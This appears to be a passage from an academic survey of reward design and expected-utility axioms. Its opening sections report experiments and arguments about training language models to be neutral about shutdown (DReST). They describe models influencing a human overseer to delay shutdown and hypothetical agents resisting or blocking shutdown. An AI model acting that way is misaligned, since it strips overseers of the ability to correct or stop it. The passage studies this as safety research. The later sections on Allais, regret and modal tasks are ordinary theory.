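Cullen and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on 400 written versions of the task. Each prompt described two coins and a button, and offered five actions. On 1,000 new prompts with larger coin values, a model trained with an ordinary reward always pressed the button and took the larger coin. A DReST model did so 436 times, and took the smaller coin without pressing the button the other 564 times. Each choice was the best available for its trajectory length. Across five training runs, DReST models averaged 1.000 for usefulness and 0.966 for neutrality. The new prompts had the same form as the training prompts, so this was an easier test of generalisation than the new grids.

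A further test is closer to the shutdown problem. The model could leave a human overseer alone or influence when the overseer would shut it down. In the published example, the numbers were:

| Option | Early shutdown | Late shutdown | Expected coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the overseer alone | 21 coins, probability 0.9 | 46 coins, probability 0.1 | 23.5 |
| Influence the overseer | 8 coins, probability 0.25 | 30 coins, probability 0.75 | 24.5 |

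On 100 such prompts, ordinary models chose to influence the overseer 91 percent of the time and DReST models 47 percent.

Cullen and colleagues report a reduction in the rate of resistance, but a neutral agent would never influence the overseer, because leaving the overseer alone gives more coins at either length. A rate of 47 percent is about what a model would produce by choosing between the two options at random. The result fits a model that learned to answer this kind of question at random at least as well as it fits one that learned not to give up coins for a later shutdown. Cullen and colleagues list proper tests of neutrality in uncertain environments as future work.

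### Does random choice show a missing preference?

A person who always splits their lunches evenly between two restaurants may have no preference between them, or may like variety. Someone who likes variety would pay to keep the split even. Thornley's argument requires an agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths, but DReST explicitly rewards variety in length.

If shutdown is partly random and the trainer counts the lengths that actually occur, an agent that learned exactly what this reward favours would give up coins to resist shutdown whenever early shutdown was too likely. In the example with two episodes, an agent that faces early shutdown with probability 0.9 expects a total reward of 1.968, compared with 2.001 at even odds. It would therefore gain by giving up as much as 1.7 percent of its coins to even out the odds. With the settings from the language-model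 experiment (λ = 0.8 and 32 episodes), the figure rises to about 19 percent.

In Thornley's account, the formula teaches agents to choose randomly when lengths are certain, but neutrality also requires that they be unwilling to give anything up to make one length more likely. Thornley expects this unwillingness to come from the general competence that ordinary training produces. For example, a coffee-fetching agent that bribed the barista to favour the right-hand one of two identical cups would waste its user's money, so Thornley expects training to remove the habit. That is plausible for coffee, but whether it carries over to shutdown, after training that rewarded an even spread of lengths, is an empirical question, and the overseer test gives little support so far.

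A related worry is that an agent might complete its preferences over time. It could pick a trajectory length at random when someone switches it on, then defend that choice as if it had preferred it all along. Wentworth and Lorell's case against incomplete preferences supports this worry, although *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes their case with Thornley's proposal specifically in mind. Thornley answers that the preferences relevant in deployment are already complete and still do not depend on the chance of shutdown.

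That answer shifts the objection to independence, since agents that violate independence can also be money-pumped. Thornley accepts that an agent might change its preferences to avoid this, but expects the change to be difficult and to use up resources. He expects a neutral agent to choose the method that uses the fewest resources, which people would probably notice easily.

### When neutrality permits resistance

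Even a perfectly neutral agent can block shutdown by accident. If the most convenient site for a paperclip factory is on top of the shutdown button, the agent builds there, because it would make fewer paperclips by building elsewhere. Thornley recommends having several independent ways to shut the agent down.

Another exception arises when surviving an attempt at resistance would be evidence that the agent is powerful. Suppose that in the paperclip example, an agent that resists and is still running concludes that it can make 10 paperclips in the second step. Resisting is worse given an early shutdown (0 against 1) and better given a late one (10 against 3), so neutrality doesn't determine the choice. With equal scales, resisting has the higher full score, 10 against 4. Thornley replies that surviving after a feeble attempt would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore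 put almost nothing into resisting, and would hardly change its chance of shutdown.

The reversal with X, Y and Z has a practical counterpart, which Thornley calls "managing the news". Before a coin toss, an agent may want to build a robot that will delay shutdown if the result of the toss means high earnings, because this raises average earnings in long runs. In Thornley's example, the robot raises that average from \$2.50 to \$3.33 and leaves the average for short runs at \$2. If the robot costs \$1, both averages are lower than they would be without it, so the agent doesn't build it. The defence again depends on resistance being expensive enough, and people can help by raising the cost.

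Ignoring the chance of shutdown also makes an agent reckless. Suppose it can earn \$1 honestly or steal \$2, and will earn another \$100 if it is still running afterwards. Stealing leads to shutdown 99 percent of the time and honest work 1 percent. Honest work brings in \$100 on average and theft \$3, but the neutral agent steals because theft leaves it a dollar richer whether or not it is shut down. Thornley accepts that this is a real drawback. But the agent doesn't resist the shutdown that follows, so its developers can retrain it to count theft itself as bad. They can repeat this as often as needed, provided the training for neutrality worked the first time.

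## What may be counted as part of the outcome

Whether a goal breaks an axiom depends on which outcomes count as the same. The robot with a variance penalty broke independence because collecting one can in the morning and another in the afternoon counted as the same outcome whether the morning's can was certain or found by chance. If the designer treats these as two outcomes with different utilities, the contradiction disappears. Philosophers have defended expected utility in this way against its best-known counterexamples, but a designer can turn only some of these redescriptions into a reward.

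### The Allais paradox

The economist Maurice Allais published the most famous counterexample in 1953. A person chooses between options p₁ and q₁, and then between p₂ and q₂. A draw from an urn of 100 numbered balls determines the prize, in millions of francs:

| Option | Balls 1–10 | Ball 11 | Balls 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| q₁ | 500 | 0 | 100 |
| p₂ | 100 | 100 | 0 |
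| q₂ | 500 | 0 | 0 |

Allais thought it reasonable to choose p₁, because it brings a fortune for certain, and then q₂, because the chances of winning are nearly equal and the prize is five times as large. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais's argument was about "the rational man", not about how real people choose.

No utility function fits both choices. Preferring p₁ to q₁ requires

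$$u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.89\,u(100) + 0.01\,u(0),$$

which simplifies to $0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0)$. Preferring q₂ to p₂ requires the opposite inequality.

Let L be a gamble that pays 500 with probability 10/11 and nothing otherwise. In both choices, one option gives an 11 percent chance of receiving 100, and the other gives an 11 percent chance of playing L. The remaining 89 percent brings 100 in the first choice and nothing in the second, whichever option the person picks. Changing what happens in that 89 percent reverses the person's preference, which violates even weak independence.

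Leonard Savage, who developed a leading version of expected utility theory, at first made choices that violated it too. In *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*, Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine how he came to see these choices as a mistake. Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, report that Allais defended such choices by arguing that a 1 percent chance of winning nothing matters more when it stands alone than when it adds to an already large chance of winning nothing.

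### Nothing, after passing up a certain win

Someone who chooses q₁ and draws ball 11 has turned down a certain 100 million and will probably regret it. Someone who chooses q₂ and draws the same ball was likely to get nothing whichever option they chose. Suppose we treat these as different outcomes and write $0_r$ for "nothing, after passing up a certain win". The two preferences now require

$$0.11\,u(100) > 0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0_r)$$

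and

$$0.10\,u(500) + 0.01\,u(0) > 0.11\,u(100).$$

These are compatible. For example, let the utilities of 0, 100 and 500 be 0, 1 and 1.2, and let $0_r$ have utility −2. Then p₁ has an expected utility of 1 and q₁ has 0.99, while q₂ has 0.12 and p₂ has 0.11. Independence no longer links the two choices, because q₁ and q₂ now give different outcomes on ball 11.

Baccelli and Mongin object that this redescription is incomplete. A person prone to regret who chose p₁ and drew one of balls 1 to 10 would be annoyed too, because they missed 500 million. If that annoyance lowers the utility of their 100 million by more than 0.1, q₁ scores higher than p₁, and the redescription no longer explains the preference for p₁. Baccelli and Mongin also conclude that a fully developed theory of regret or disappointment can preserve the axiom or reproduce Allais's choices, but not both.

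### A fair toss for a treat

A parent has one treat and two children, Ann and Bob. The parent is indifferent between giving it to Ann and giving it to Bob, but would rather toss a fair coin to decide than choose either child outright. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina, 1989) gives this example, which is a version of one that Peter Diamond used in 1967 to criticise Harsanyi's theorem about group utility.

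The utility of the toss is the average of the utilities of its two results, so it can't be higher than both. The parent also violates weak independence. Giving the treat to Bob is at least as good as giving it to Ann, so it should still be at least as good after both options are mixed evenly with giving it to Bob. But the mixing leaves the first option unchanged and turns the second into the coin toss, which the parent prefers.

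Fudenberg and Levine (2010), in *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence*, show that the conflict can arise even when what is being shared can be divided. For instance, someone might choose 8 for themselves and 5 for another person over 7 each. But if a coin flip first decides whether they face this choice or get 1,000 while the other person gets nothing, they might prefer 7 each, because the other person already risks getting nothing. This change in preference violates independence. Fudenberg and Levine find that five leading economic models of fairness fail to capture such concerns when extended to lotteries by taking expected utility.

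Redescribing the outcomes again removes the conflict. If giving a child the treat after a fair toss has utility 1 and giving it without a toss has utility 0, the toss has an expected utility of 1 and is the best option. This also explains why the parent doesn't keep tossing. Once Ann has won the toss, a parent who considered only the remaining options would prefer another toss to giving her the treat. But if the first toss counts as part of the outcome, the parent can give Ann the treat, because she has already won it fairly.

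In both examples, the value of what happens depends on what could have happened. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, separate two ideas that would rule this out. *Ethical actualism* is the view that only what actually happens matters. *Separability* is their name for the requirement behind independence, that the value of what would happen if the coin landed heads doesn't depend on what would happen if it landed tails. They argue that rationality requires neither. Their theory assigns value to facts about what could have happened, so it can represent both Allais's preferences and the parent's without treating them as expected utility.

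### When every choice fits

Redescribing outcomes risks excusing any pattern of choice. Suppose someone prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. These preferences violate transitivity unless "tea when the alternative was coffee" and "tea when the alternative was water" count as different outcomes. If every drink is divided this way, the three choices involve six different outcomes and can't form a cycle. Filipović discusses this way of protecting transitivity in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, along with John Broome's warning that it can make the requirement vacuous.

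There is even a general recipe for goals that give each lottery a numerical score V. Label every trajectory with the lottery it came from, and let the utility of trajectory τ from lottery A be

$$u(\tau, A) = V(A).$$

Every trajectory in A then has the same utility, so A's expected utility is V(A). Variance penalties, tail averages and max–min fairness all become expected utilities in this way, and the axioms no longer distinguish them from any other goal. Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's complaint that "no longer is zero the same as zero". They also quote Amos Tversky's conclusion that, without limits on how outcomes may be redescribed, the theory is empty both as a guide to action and as a prediction of it.

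Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, accepts that any behaviour can fit expected utility theory, since we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave that way. He doesn't see this as a problem. On this view, the theory describes how goals, information and actions fit together, and places no limits on the goals. This is little help to a designer who wants to know whether a reward can express a goal, because they would just be rewarding the agent for following a policy they already know to be right.

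Broome's solution is to treat outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. The parent passes this test if having had a fair chance matters to a child. The tea drinker fails it unless there is some reason to value tea less when the alternative is water. The designer with a variance penalty would have to claim that a day with two cans is worse because there might have been none that morning. That seems hard to justify for a single robot, though less so for a factory that wants uniform components.

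This test makes the axioms meaningful again, but it relies on a judgement about which preferences are reasonable. Schwarz objects that someone may prefer x to y even if reason requires indifference. It would be more natural to describe this person as acting consistently on an irrational desire than as violating expected utility. Baccelli and Mongin add, following James Dreier, that a good reason for a preference may not be the reason the person actually has. For example, politeness could justify taking the second-largest slice of cake, but the person who took it may not have been thinking about politeness.

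### Risk as a feature of the whole lottery

The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that risk-averse people's preferences don't require redescribing the outcomes. Someone may choose p₁ without expecting any regret, and may think winning nothing is equally bad however it happens. They care about how the possible prizes are distributed, which is a feature of the whole lottery, not of any one prize.

Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility* starts with the utility of the worst prize. It then adds the gain from each step up to a better prize, weighted by a function r of the probability of getting at least that much:

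$$u(x_1) + \sum_{i \ge 2} r\big(P(\text{at least } x_i)\big)\,\big[u(x_i) - u(x_{i-1})\big].$$

If r(p) = p, the formula is ordinary expected utility. With r(p) = p², and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for prizes of 0, 100 and 500, it gives Allais's choices without a term for regret. The values are 1 for p₁ and 0.9901 for q₁ in the first choice, and 0.0121 for p₂ and 0.02 for q₂ in the second.

The tail average has the same form. For an average over the worst half of outcomes, u is the return, and r is 0 up to a probability of one half and then rises in a straight line to 1. A designer who uses a tail average can therefore use Buchak's defence that caution is a reasonable attitude to lotteries and doesn't require any trajectory to be worse than its return indicates. Buchak intends the theory as an account of ideal rationality (Briggs 2015, a review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*).

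Pettigrew's *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory* (2015) argues that expected utility can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory can. Buchak's *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* denies this and also maintains that agents who follow the risk-weighted formula are rational. The money pumps against violations of independence are relevant to this second claim, but *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues that they can't settle it. If an agent values features of lotteries for their own sake, ending up with worse outcomes doesn't show that it has failed by its own standards.

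Thoma and Weisberg (2019) argue in *No escape from Allais* that Buchak's theory applies only when outcomes include everything the agent cares about, and that Allais's choices are then hard to derive from it. A person who takes a guaranteed 100 million still faces life's other risks, so p₁ is no longer free of risk. Bradley and Stefánsson also point out that the theory can't explain the parent's preference, because a lottery's risk-weighted score is never higher than the utility of its best prize, and the parent ranks the toss above both of its results.

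### Outcomes that cannot be mixed

Redescription also runs into difficulty with the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, whose axioms apply to all lotteries, including those that give a single outcome for certain. "Ann gets the treat after a fair toss" can't be certain, because a fair toss would have given Bob a chance too. *Fairness and risk attitudes* raises the question of whether any redescription can capture Diamond's judgement without contradiction.

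Without the impossible lotteries, preferences no longer determine the utility of every outcome. In the parent's problem, the two outcomes that mention a fair toss can then appear only together and with equal probability, so only their average utility matters. Utilities of 1 and 1 give the same choices as utilities of 10 and −8. The theorem normally determines utilities up to a shift and a change of scale, but this requires lotteries that mix each outcome with others in any proportion.

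The parent could instead describe the toss by what people can observe, such as "the coin lands heads and Ann gets the treat". A two-headed coin can make this outcome certain, so all the mixtures make sense. But the original conflict returns. To a parent who cares about the children's chances, tossing a two-headed coin is no better than simply giving Ann the treat, and tossing a two-tailed coin is no better than giving it to Bob. Yet the parent prefers an even mixture of these two tosses to either one alone, because the mixture gives each child an equal chance. The parent cares about the probabilities, which no description of what actually happened contains.

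### What happened and what could have happened

The same distinction determines which goals a reward can express. A designer can always include an event from the run in the state. If a robot hands out the treat, the designer can give the robot a reward of 1 for tossing a coin and following the result, and 0 for anything else. This goal is an expected utility over trajectories, so full recovery is possible.

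However, the robot is rewarded for tossing a coin, not for being fair. It does what the parent wants if all the available coins are fair. But if it can choose between a fair coin and a two-headed one, it earns the same reward for tossing either, although the parent cares very much which one it uses. The designer can withhold the reward for the two-headed coin if the robot can recognise it, but this works only for the kinds of trick the designer has anticipated.

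Passing up a certain win is similar. If a screen offers the robot 100 for certain and the robot refuses, the record contains both the offer and the refusal, so the designer can penalise the robot if it then ends up with nothing. But if the robot has to draw from an urn without being told what is in it, two runs can have identical records even though the robot passed up a certain win in one and only a likely win in the other. Both runs must then get the same reward, however much the robot remembers.

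A measurement can add some facts about the environment to the record. For example, a designer could have a trusted inspector test the coin or count the balls, and make the reward depend on the report. The reward then expresses the goal in every environment where the reports are accurate.

### Always being able to return

Some ordinary instructions are explicitly about what could happen. Skalse and Abate call them *modal tasks* and give the example "you should always be able to return to the start state". This requires the agent to keep the option of returning, but not to return.

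A modal task can be represented by a function $R^{\Diamond}(s, a, \tau)$, which depends on the state s and action a, like a Markov reward, but also on the environment's transition probabilities τ (not a trajectory here). For example, a modal reward might be 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which the agent can no longer reach the start.

Their Theorem 3 shows that for any given environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies exactly as the modal reward does. It also shows that no single ordinary reward does this in every environment unless the task is *vacuous*. A task is vacuous if an ordinary reward could reproduce every difference made by the task's dependence on the environment.

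Both parts are easy to prove. The first holds because, in a known environment, the designer can fill in the transition probabilities, which leaves a function of the state and action. The second follows from the definition of "vacuous", so the difficulty is in showing that a particular task isn't vacuous.

Suppose the can-collecting robot can stay in the corridor, for a score of 0, or enter a storeroom and pick up a can, for a score of 1. It loses 2 if it enters a room from which it can't get back to its charger. The day ends as soon as it picks up the can.

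| Office | Stay in the corridor | Enter the storeroom | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storeroom door opens from inside | 0 | 1 | Enter |
| Storeroom door locks behind the robot | 0 | −1 | Stay |

If the robot enters the storeroom, its trajectory is the same in both offices, because it never tries the door. Any reward that depends only on the trajectory therefore assigns the same return to entering in both offices, so in one of them it must give the wrong choice at least as high a return as the right one. This holds even if the reward uses the complete history, so the limitation goes beyond the Markov rewards that Skalse and Abate study.

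The task satisfies all four axioms in each office, since an ordinary reward expresses it there. But its ranking of the same two lotteries over trajectories reverses from one office to the other, so it isn't a single preference over lotteries.

In a known environment, the designer gets more than one-environment recovery, because the reward ranks all policies correctly instead of only identifying the best one. Skalse and Abate still consider this unsatisfactory because, as with tree-shaped environments, the designer would have to know the environment in detail, here well enough to list all the states from which the agent can reach the start.

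Requiring the robot to return to its charger every evening would make the instruction about what actually happens. This works in every office if each day's record includes the evening, but the robot must make a trip the designer may not want. A program could also estimate the transition probabilities as it learns and work out which rooms have a way back. The reward would then change with these estimates. Algorithms already exist for some modal tasks, including several that aim to avoid side effects.

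Skalse and Abate suggest that modal instructions may be safer when a designer trains a robot in an imperfect simulation. A robot that has learned only to avoid unsafe states might pass very close to one, and an error in the simulation could then cause an accident in the real world. A modal instruction to avoid states from which the robot could quickly reach an unsafe one leaves more room for error.

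### A state that neither policy reaches

A goal can also depend on what the agent would do in situations that never arise. In an example by David Abel and colleagues, an environment has a left state and a right state, with actions 1 and 2 in each. The designer accepts only the policy that chooses 2 on the left and 1 on the right. But an agent that chooses 2 on the left never reaches the right state, so a policy that chooses 2 in both states behaves the same way. No Markov reward can therefore give the accepted policy a higher value than this other policy.

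According to Bowling and colleagues, this *steady-state* example violates their assumption that a goal ranks policies by the lotteries they produce, but it violates no axiom. Memory does not help, because the two policies also leave identical records. By contrast, the entailment example, in which the designer wants different actions in the two states, violates temporal γ-indifference, the extra axiom for Markov rewards.

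The designer may still have a good reason to prefer one of the policies, such as that someone might pick the robot up and put it down in the right-hand state. If so, the designer should include that possibility in the environment. If there is even a 1 percent chance of it, the two policies produce different lotteries, and a reward for choosing action 1 in the right-hand state makes the accepted policy better. If the designer is certain that the robot will never be in that state but still cares what it would do there, the preference is about the policy itself, and no reward for what happens in a run can express it.
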